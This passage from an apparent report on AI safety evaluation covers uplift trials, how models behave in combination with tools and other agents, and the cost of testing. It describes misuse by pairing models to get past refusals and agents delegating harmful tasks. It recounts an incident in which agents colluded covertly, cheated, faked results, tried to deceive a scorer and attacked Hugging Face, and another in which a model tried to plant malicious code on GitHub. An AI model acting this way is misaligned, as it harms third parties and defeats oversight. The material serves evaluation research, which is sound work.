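A human trial with the safeguards on is a more direct measure. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran one for AISI and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). They gave 157 people hacking challenges, half of them with AI and half without. Half of the AI users met refusals, and 40% of those had to try again at least three times.

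Most of the estimated gains were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. The novices gained most at the beginning, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going.

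Evaluators cannot simply multiply an uplift result from one study by a safeguard result from another. The people who get past safeguards are probably more skilled or persistent than the average participant, so the model may help them more or less than it helps a typical novice.

### Results about last year's models

Participants in Active Site's trial began work on 26 June 2025. They got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so most of the work involved older models. The results appeared on 18 February 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The RAND trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and its results came out in late May. By then, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack with no human help, so a novice's own hacking skill mattered less than it had when the trial began.

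How quickly a trial goes out of date depends on why its participants failed. A better model might not change much if they failed because they were clumsy with their hands, but it could remove the obstacle if they failed because the earlier model was wrong. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague went through the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

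Hong and colleagues saw the same problem in the DNA assembly task, which only 16% of the AI group completed, compared with 18% of the internet group. Better advice would probably make the most difference on this task. The newer models' accuracy still doesn't show how many novices would now finish, because they would also have to ask good questions, follow the advice and do the other tasks.

Evaluators could still re-ask old questions within days of getting a new model, and repeat a trial only if the answers to the questions that had held people back improved a lot. Active Site wants to repeat its trial regularly. Preparing the laboratory, approvals and analysis in advance would save months, but the practical work would still take eight weeks, which is longer than most evaluators have access to a model before its release. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to host such work permanently.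 Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Obstacles peculiar to misuse

Misuse tests rely on a small group of specialists, who write the questions, judge the protocols, attack the safeguards and decide what is safe to publish. A virologist who spends a month on a question set is unavailable for a trial. Automated graders only partly replace these specialists, since someone has to check the graders. AISI had some AI-written protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that its scoring reflected what worked.

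Some of the relevant knowledge is classified. A private evaluator may not know which step caused past weapons programmes to fail, and so may treat a dangerous answer as harmless or worry about one that any textbook contains. Government specialists may know but be unable to say. A partial solution is for government to choose the subject and a private company to build the test. For DualChem, the government chose chemistry. The officials who understand the threat best may still have to report a verdict without the evidence behind it, which outsiders cannot check.

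Publishing a test can create a hazard. Attackers can learn which problems matter from a detailed list of questions, and they can copy a jailbreak from a description of it. AISI therefore publishes the outcome of its safeguard tests and the effort they took, but not the techniques or the riskiest tasks. Hong and colleagues could publish far more because their cells, virus and DNA were harmless, and an advisory board that included virology and national security experts reviewed the risks first. But using harmless materials also makes it less certain how far the results apply to a dangerous virus.

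The last unknown is how many people would try. A trial estimates one person's chance of success, which must be multiplied by the number of attempts to get the expected number of successes. If a model raises that chance from 1% to 2%, it adds an average of 0.1 successful attacks when ten people try and ten when 1,000 try. The model might also increase the number of attempts by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up at the start. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, and studying paid volunteers does not show how common the intention is.

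### Do these tests exaggerate the danger?

People who think so can point to what the tests leave out. Experts write the questions in technical language that a novice would not use. Active Site gave its participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The participants never had to combine their separate tasks into one project, and the virus they produced is generally simpler to make than influenza. An attacker would also have to produce a dangerous virus in quantity and spread it. Even a strongly positive trial would therefore have shown help with only part of an attack.

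The study may also understate how much a model would help a determined attacker. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, worked alone, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, although judging cells by eye was part of the work. A determined attacker could spend a year on the project, recruit others, and use biology software or several models together.

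More practice with AI might not have helped as much as this suggests. In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with the model succeeded more often. Neither finding settles whether more use helps, because people choose how much to use a model, and both struggling and diligent people may ask more questions.

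Both trials also focused on people with limited skills. Someone with a biology degree starts much closer to success and is better at spotting bad advice, so a smaller improvement could make that person dangerous. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students.

The charge of exaggeration is strongest against question sets, because novices with AI did far worse in the laboratory than the models' scores suggested. It is weaker against the trial, which leaves out much of what makes an attack difficult but also tested models that have since been replaced. The reanalysis suggests that newer models no longer make some of the errors that held participants back. An evaluator can reasonably say that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but would be guessing if they said the same about models from late 2026.

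The verdict also depends on what the model is compared with. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet. The *Beam* report compares its model with open-weight models that anyone can already download, and calls the added biological risk immaterial. That comparison is right for deciding whether one more release makes things worse. But if every developer uses it, each new model can seem to add little over the last while the help available to an attacker keeps growing. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting both comparisons and keeping the internet-only baseline the same from year to year.

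## Testing models in combination with tools, people and other models

An uplift trial measures a person and a model together, because nobody can work out the joint result from their separate scores. The same problem arises when a developer connects a model to software, another model or hundreds of copies of itself.

Statisticians measure what a combination adds by comparing four results:

interaction = result with both components − result with the first alone − result with the second alone + result with neither

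For example, an evaluator could measure how often a model completes a harmful task with and without web search, and with and without a second model that checks its work.

| | No second model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 2% | 6% |
| Web search | 5% | 40% |

Web search alone raises the model's success rate from 2% to 5%, and the second model alone raises it to 6%. If these gains added up, the model would succeed 9% of the time with both. It succeeds 40% of the time, so the interaction is 40 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 31 points. The formula adds back the 2% baseline because subtracting both single-component results removes it twice. An evaluator who tested the components one at a time would have seen a success rate of at most 6%.

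The size of an interaction depends on how the evaluator expected the effects to combine. Web search multiplies the success rate by 2.5 and the second model triples it, so someone who expected the effects to multiply would predict 15% and find 25 unexplained percentage points instead of 31. Interactions can also be negative, when the combination performs worse than its parts would suggest.

### A model and the software around it

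Most safety tests question a model on its own, but companies usually deploy it inside a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores stay the same inside one. Six models answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, the second used several agents, and the third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts for separate workers and merged their answers. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Gringras registered the plan in advance and scored 60,112 answers.

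The first two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which is within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided to treat as no real difference. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, but this may be due more to the test than to the models. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the workers answered an open question. Gringras found that switching between these two formats can by itself move a score by about 5 to 20 points.

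The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. By the formula, the interaction between model and scaffold is 35.6 points. An evaluator who tested map-reduce only on Llama 4 would have recommended it as a safety improvement.

The study covers fairly mild problems, and a model answering questions has little opportunity to misuse a tool. Opus 4.6 also helped build the software for the experiment, so Gringras wants another team to repeat it with a different model in that role.

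What a model has permission to do can matter more than its scaffold. In AISI's tests, adding one sentence about what was in scope made GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks much rarer.

### One user with two models

Someone who wants to do harm can use several companies' products. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models that refuse malicious requests with weaker ones that often comply. The strong model did the difficult but harmless part of a job, and the weak model did the easy, malicious part. One experiment used 300 tasks that each required writing working code with a deliberate security flaw.

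The table shows the results when Jones and colleagues combined Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, with four weaker models. Opus scored zero alone, and a user with no model would also score zero, so the interaction is easy to calculate.

| Weaker model | Best score alone | Score with Claude 3 Opus | Interaction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
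| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B scored almost the same alone, but Opus helped one of them four times as much as the other. An evaluator could not have predicted this from their separate scores. The weaker model's best score alone includes runs in which it split the job into steps and did them all itself, so splitting the job does not explain the gains.

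These models are now old, and Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the code. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with recent models and a stricter design. A small model without safeguards worked on hacking tasks and could consult a stronger model that still had its safeguards. Russinovich and colleagues counted only tasks that the strong model could solve but refused to when asked directly under a safety policy, and that the small model had failed three times using the same software without help. They then let the small model consult the strong one and changed nothing else.

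With GPT-5.5 as the consultant, the small model Gemma-4-31B solved 8 of its 14 qualifying tasks. The even smaller Gemma-4-12B solved only 2 of 21, so the gain depended on how well the small model could use the help. Size was not the only factor, since on a second set of tasks, drawn from real software projects, Gemma-4-31B solved 3 of 9 and the similarly sized Muse-Glimmer-30B solved none of 22.

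These fractions cover only tasks that the small model had already failed, so they are not success rates for hacking in general. They may also be slightly too high, because a model that failed three times through bad luck might have succeeded in three more attempts without any help.

The same paper shows why an evaluator should keep the software constant. Another model graded Gemma-4-31B's answers to biological weapons questions. Gemma scored 62 out of 100 alone, 75 with the software, and 83 with both the software and consultations. Comparing only the first and last scores would credit the consultations with all 21 points, although 13 came from the software.

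A model's risk can change after release even if the model does not. If another company publishes a better small model, a frontier model that evaluators cleared last year may become more useful to an attacker. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing a model in combination with others for as long as it is available.

### Agents that work together

Companies also build systems in which one agent gives instructions to others. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that testing each agent separately is not always enough to show that such a system is safe. It defines a system as unsafe if any of its agents ever requests a program from a list of dangerous ones. It then constructs two families of numbered agents. Each agent is safe alone on every possible input, but a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when their numbers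 match.

Each agent is dangerous only when paired with its match in the other family, like a lock and its key. With 1,000 agents in each family, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs are dangerous, so an evaluator who tested 100 pairs at random would have about a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one. The proof shows that such systems are possible, but not how often they occur in practice.

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for the problem in real models by giving six of them 49 harmful tasks. Each model worked first as a single agent and then in a pair, where one copy acted as a manager that could delegate the task to the other. The table shows how many tasks the models fully carried out.

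| Model | Single agent | Manager and subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 of 49 (31%) | 38 of 49 (78%) |
| Qwen3-Max | 7 (14%) | 31 (63%) |
| GPT-5 | 11 (22%) | 18 (37%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (24%) | 14 (29%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 (24%) | 10 (20%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 (20%) | 2 (4%) |

In pairs, DeepSeek became much more dangerous, while Claude became safer because its managers refused most tasks outright. The results for Gemini and Kimi changed by two tasks each, which could easily be chance.

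The comparison has two weaknesses. Unlike the single agents, the managers were also under pressure to perform, such as a deadline, so delegation may not explain the whole change. The scoring is also hard to interpret. GPT-5's managers passed on the harmful intent in only 1 of the 49 tasks, yet its subordinates "fully executed" 18. Ying and colleagues conclude that the managers had not removed all the harm. But they define full execution as carrying out the instruction the subordinate received, and some of those 18 instructions may have been harmless by then. Excluding harmless instructions might eliminate the increases for Qwen and GPT-5, but not the increase for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's managers removed the harmful intent from 12 tasks, which leaves at least 26 harmful ones that its subordinates carried out, compared with 15 for the single agent.

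When Ying and colleagues gave the subordinates tools, managers refused less often with all six models. Claude's refusals fell from 71% to 33%, although its subordinates never made a malicious tool call. One safeguard, making agents accountable for what they delegated, cut DeepSeek's harmful delegation from 65% to 6% but raised GPT-5's full execution from 37% to 53%.

Evaluators can avoid the first weakness by changing one thing at a time. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this in 15 simulated scenarios, varying only how the agents interact (for example, who can talk to whom) while keeping their roles, instructions and goals fixed. It repeats each condition several times.

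Some failures take time to develop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends assembling the whole system in a closed environment, as similar as possible to the one it will operate in, and letting the agents interact over many rounds. This is harder than a question-and-answer test because the evaluator needs every agent and all the infrastructure between them.

### People and institutions

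People can reduce what a model achieves. In the biology study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, the models often did better alone than when novices used them, which is a negative interaction between model and user.

RAND's hacking trial can be read the same way. On the easiest attack, AI helped people with technical backgrounds 13 points less than it helped novices, which is an interaction between AI and experience. But most of the gains measured in the trial were uncertain, and the difference between two such gains is even less certain.

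A model's effects also depend on the institution using it. A company may have a person approve everything an agent does, but that person may be checking hundreds of requests a day. Evaluators can recruit 150 volunteers for a trial, but they will rarely find 150 companies willing to have approval procedures randomly assigned to them. They will usually have to study a few institutions closely, without being able to separate the effects of the model, the staff and the rules.

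### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose a developer offers ten optional components, such as web search, long-term memory and access to email. Customers can switch each one on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. The ten components form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. These counts assume that each component has only one version and the model never changes.

Interactions also take more runs to measure than the effects of single components. In a balanced two-by-two test, a quarter of the runs go to each of the four combinations. To estimate the average effect of web search, called a main effect, the evaluator compares the half of the runs that had it with the half that didn't. To estimate the interaction, they have to compare two differences, each of which comes from only half of the runs. If N is the total number of runs and σ² is the variance of a single run's result,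 the variances of the two estimates are:

main effect: 4σ² ÷ N

interaction: 16σ² ÷ N

An evaluator needs four times as many runs to detect an interaction as to detect a main effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half as large. For a task that the model completes about half the time, the evaluator needs roughly 800 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 10 percentage points. For the same chance of detecting an interaction, they need about 3,100 runs if it is 10 points and about 12,500 if it is 5 points.

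Large interactions are much easier to detect. The 31-point interaction in the invented example would take only about 120 runs to detect, provided the evaluator had thought to test that pair. If the evaluator tested all 45 pairs, about two would look like interactions at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even if none were real.

Evaluators can test far fewer configurations if they choose them systematically. Six configurations are enough to cover all four on/off combinations for every pair of the ten components, and twelve are enough to cover all eight combinations for every group of three. Software testers use this method to find faults that appear whenever two or three particular settings coincide.

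Pairwise testing works less well for AI models because their failures are often intermittent. If a dangerous combination causes harm in one run in 100, the evaluator needs about 300 runs of a configuration to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The evaluator also can't tell from six configurations which pair was responsible, and another component may hide the failure.

An evaluator can estimate all 45 pairwise interactions separately by using a standard design that tests 128 of the 1,024 configurations. Every run counts towards every estimate, so the 3,100 runs needed for one pair, about 24 per configuration, would be enough for all 45.

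This saving depends on interactions among three or more components being small. That is often a reasonable assumption in manufacturing, where statisticians developed such designs. It is riskier for agents, which may need a motive, a tool, enough time and somebody to help, all together, to do serious damage. The evaluator also has to know what the components are, and in the most serious incident of 2026 one of them was a means of communication that nobody had intended to provide.

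### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on several of its models. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

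ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the way the instructions require. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered each other while doing so. One agent posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They held these answers back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score on the first night.

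The agents also organised themselves. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, which allowed experiments that a lone agent could not have run. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but wanted to help the group.

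A test of one agent would have revealed part of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, had already cheated heavily in METR's tests in June, which showed its tendency to cheat but not its ability to organise hundreds of other agents. A short test of the whole group might also have missed the attack, which did not begin in earnest until the third day.

METR thinks the group of agents reached milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. But nobody has measured the effect of the interaction, because there was no comparison group. METR notes that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period METR studied. A proper measurement would run the same agents in a closed copy of the environment on both possible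 and impossible tasks, each with and without a way to communicate.

### Six days with the records

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice because the first sets of records were incomplete. Over six days, they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and obtained the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning.

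The investigators checked whether the records were complete by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. At least 96 transcripts contained results that the agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

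Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so people could read only a small part of them. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. These AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and so understated how deceptive some of the behaviour was.

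Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed any lies. A model from another company would have been a useful check, at least on a sample of the transcripts.

The other 95% of the agents were copies of a model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a prototype for internal research that was never intended for release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the model after the incident and that even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but could not test how changing the instructions, removing the impossible tasks or taking away the message board would affect their behavior. They also had no direct access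 to OpenAI's infrastructure data and had to request each dataset.

With this access, the investigators could establish the order of events, which models took part, how the models cooperated and what reasons they gave. These findings are fairly secure because the investigators could compare the messages with the reasoning of the agents that sent and read them. The explanation for the events is weaker. Impossible tasks, long running times and contact with other agents all seem to have contributed, but the investigators could not tell which of them was necessary.

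The agreed scope excluded some important questions, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI looked into the first question itself, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was also out of scope.

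Answering these questions would take a much larger investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal, in which outsiders would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests a quicker, narrower inquiry first to establish the basic facts. The six days at OpenAI were an inquiry of this narrower kind.

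### Judging the system or the model

If so much depends on the combination, evaluators might do better to judge each deployed system than to make general claims about models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this view. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to apply to a defined service, including its version, tools, users, permitted uses and human oversight. A finding about one setting should not automatically carry over to another, and a new version of the model should trigger a new review.

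Gringras's results support them, since the same scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less. Ying and colleagues' results also support them. A buyer who knew only the single-agent figures would have thought Qwen slightly safer than Claude, and would have had no reason to expect Claude to be safer when it delegates.

The obvious objection is that testing these combinations takes too much work. A popular model may be part of thousands of products, and even one product can have 1,024 configurations. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses don't need an outside check. They point out that if the same model screens job applicants and drafts emails, only the screening may justify one. Access to information is also a problem, because the companies that deploy a model know how they use it but rarely have the developer's information about it, while the developer may know little about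 their systems.

The argument for testing the model is that some dangers depend on whether it has a particular ability. If a model cannot help design a weapon even with every useful tool, no safeguards and plenty of time, a product with fewer tools and more restrictions should not be able to either. One thorough test could then cover thousands of deployments. Gringras's averages also give this argument some support, because two of the three scaffolds barely changed the scores.

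This argument requires that removing a component never makes the system more dangerous. That is usually plausible for ability, because a capable user can ignore a tool that doesn't help. But the tools in the test must include other models. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, an evaluator who tested Claude 3 Opus only by itself would have seen it score zero and cleared it, even though it raised a partner's success rate from 3% to 43%.

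The assumption fails for behaviour. Claude carried out fewer harmful tasks with a subordinate than alone, so testing the larger system would have made the smaller one look safer than it was. No single configuration brings out the worst behaviour in every model, and an evaluator cannot find a model's worst behaviour just by giving it more tools, collaborators and other resources.

Testing the model can therefore rule out some of the worst cases of misuse if the model clearly fails even with generous help, which happens less often as models improve. Testing the model cannot rule out bad behaviour by agents in an untested system, so evaluators should test the whole system wherever agents can reach other people's computers, money or records. This includes systems a developer uses only internally. In July, OpenAI had built the models, assembled the system and set the tasks, so it could have given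 an evaluator everything needed to test them together.

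## Running enough tests, affordably and safely

After choosing a test and setting up the system, an evaluator still has to decide how many times to run the test. One run can show that a model is able to do something, but it takes far more runs to show that the model almost never does it.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 clean runs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If customers then use it 100 million times, it could still misbehave up to 300,000 times.

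Lowering the bound tenfold costs ten times as much. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. The table uses that price.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible failures in 100 million uses | Cost at $1.84 per run |
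|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million | $180 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | $1,800 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 | $18,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 | $1.8 million |

Long tasks cost far more. A hacking task can use 50 million tokens, so a million runs would cost $50 million even at $1 per million tokens.

The bound also holds only if the test runs resemble real use and the evaluator notices every failure. If the software that checks the results catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. Repeating a scenario also provides less evidence than running a new one. Suppose an evaluator runs ten scenarios 100 times each, and whether the model misbehaves depends entirely on the scenario. The 1,000 runs then amount to ten separate tests, and ten clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

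Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. For a model that finished 6 of 10, the range would be about 26% to 88%. An evaluator could not tell the two apart, because two models with the same 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons with 10 attempts each. If the models instead succeeded in 30 and 60 of 100 attempts each, the ranges would be about 21% to 40% and 50% to 70%, and the difference would be clear.

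Auditors need fewer runs when a model succeeds consistently. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network in all 12 attempts, and the same arithmetic in reverse puts its true success rate on that test above 78%. Twelve failures would have been much less informative about safety, since a model that succeeds one time in five has a 7% chance of failing all 12.

### Estimating behaviour nobody has seen

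Evaluators can apply extreme value theory to a model's most worrying prompts. Engineers use the same method when they have 50 years of river records but must plan for a flood worse than any in them. They study how the largest floods grow as the record gets longer, then extend the curve.

The evaluator picks a harmful answer and calculates, for each test prompt, the probability that the model would give that answer. This requires access to the model's next-word probabilities. The evaluator then looks only at the highest values. The numbers in the table are invented.

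| Number of prompts | Highest probability of the harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros, from eight to four to two, so log(−log p) falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending that line, the evaluator would expect one of the next million prompts to produce the harmful answer about a third of the times it is tried. Someone who sampled one answer to each of the first 10,000 prompts would probably have seen nothing wrong.

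The forecast works only if the test prompts come from the same population as real ones and the line stays straight beyond the last measurement. A hidden trigger would break the second assumption, because results from ordinary prompts don't show what the model does when someone types the trigger. The evaluator must also be able to calculate the probability of the harmful answer, which is feasible for a sentence but not for a hacking attempt that lasts many hours and could succeed in thousands of ways.

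Anthropic used another shortcut after Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the July incident at AISI. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly restarted the task from one point in the record. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

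Replays are efficient because the evaluator doesn't have to wait for the model to reach a rare situation. But the 83% attack rate applies only once the model is in that situation. If one run in 1,000 reached it, the overall rate of attacks by this route would be about 1 in 1,200. The evaluator also needs an incident, or a good guess, to know where to start the replay.

### A year of testing

Testing every frontier model released in 2026 would mean testing about 20 models, assuming Google, Meta and xAI release three each. Anthropic released at least seven: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, counting a Fable model with the same number as part of the same release. OpenAI released at least four: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The total is plausible, since *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI tested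 more than 30 models in its first two years.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | 20 | 11 counted, 9 assumed |
| Risk areas | 4 | Misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI |
| Versions per release | 3 | Assumed: one during training, one just before release, one after an update |
| Benchmarks per assessment | 5 | Assumed |
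| Repeats of each benchmark | 8 | The number used in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* to estimate the cost of reliable results |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 240 assessments a year, and the last two raise this to 9,600 passes through a benchmark.

The repeats are worth paying for because a single run can't show whether an agent does a task reliably. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent's score can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed at the same task eight times in a row. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, the second figure would be under 2%, so it must do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

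The leaderboard cost $40,000 for 81 combinations of model and benchmark, or about $490 each. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500 per pass. The annual computing costs below use these as the low and high prices.

| Price per pass | One pass per benchmark | Eight passes per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| $490 | $0.6 million | $4.7 million |
| $9,500 | $11 million | $91 million |

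Even the high figure may be too low for some risks, because Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on GPT-6 Astra's attempts at a single set of mathematics problems.

At the low computing price, staff would probably cost more than computing. If each assessment takes three specialists 20 working days, 240 assessments need 14,400 days of work, or about 65 people working full time for a year. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $13 million. With $4.7 million for computing, the total is about $18 million, not including any new tests, laboratory trials or second opinions.

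That is about $900,000 per release, which adds 1% or 2% for a developer that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model. Most outsiders can't afford it. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the American government's testing centre was to receive about $10 million for the whole year.

The estimate is rough, and halving any of the assumptions in the table would halve the computing bill. It also assumes that the work is spread evenly over the year, but developers don't spread it that way. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running at least thousands of simulated attacks before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. At ten minutes per record, skimming the records of 2,000 attacks would take 14 people three full working days.

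### Running fewer tests

Evaluators can save money by leaving out questions that add little information. This works very well for simple question sets. Researchers cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Tests of agents have been much harder to shrink. One method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved, which reduces the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

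These methods are designed to preserve the ranking of models, not to find danger. They drop any task that every past model has failed, because it doesn't help rank those models. But the first model to solve such a task may be the one an evaluator most needs to know about.

A safer way to save is to keep every task but stop repeating it once the result is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces free software that does this. It tracks the range of plausible scores as results come in, and ends the runs when the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, this cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. An evaluator who could afford to plan only a few runs would save less.

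The software requires more data when a model seems to succeed less than 1% of the time, because the test may be meant to find a single rare success. It therefore saves the most money on tests of common behaviour, and auditors could spend those savings on looking for rare behaviour.

Evaluators also repeat one another's work. A developer, a university group and an auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends sharing the full results in a common format, such as the one developed by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers. An auditor could then spend most of its budget on new tests, though it would still have to rerun a random sample of the developer's tests to avoid taking the results on trust.

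Shared software saves staff time as well. Governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect, AISI's free framework for running evaluations. AISI has added Inspect Scout, for analysing the records of runs, and Transect, for following what an agent did. Small organisations can use these tools instead of building their own, and organisations that use the same framework can compare results more easily. But a fault in a shared tool can affect everyone's results at once. The most sensitive test questions will also stay private, even if the software is widely used.

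### Models that write and grade tests

Grading takes even more work than running the tests. PaperBench has 8,316 marking criteria, so an expert spending one minute on each would need about 139 hours to mark one pass. Automated marking costs $66 per paper with OpenAI's small o3-mini model and about $830 with the larger o1, so a better automated grader can cost more than some of the agents it marks.

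AI models can write tests too, as one did for AISI's supply-chain scenarios, but they may produce faulty tests faster than people can check them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this problem at Anthropic, which was creating practice tasks for training faster than its systems could vet them. In April, the company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as broken instructions or ways to cheat. Some human reviewers had also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

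Auditors can correct an automated grader's pass rate by having experts regrade a random sample of runs. Suppose a model grades 10,000 runs and passes 42%. Experts regrade 500 of the 10,000 and find 15 that the model wrongly passed and 5 that it wrongly failed. That is a net 10 extra passes in 500, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Experts working alone would have to grade about 2,300 runs to be as precise.

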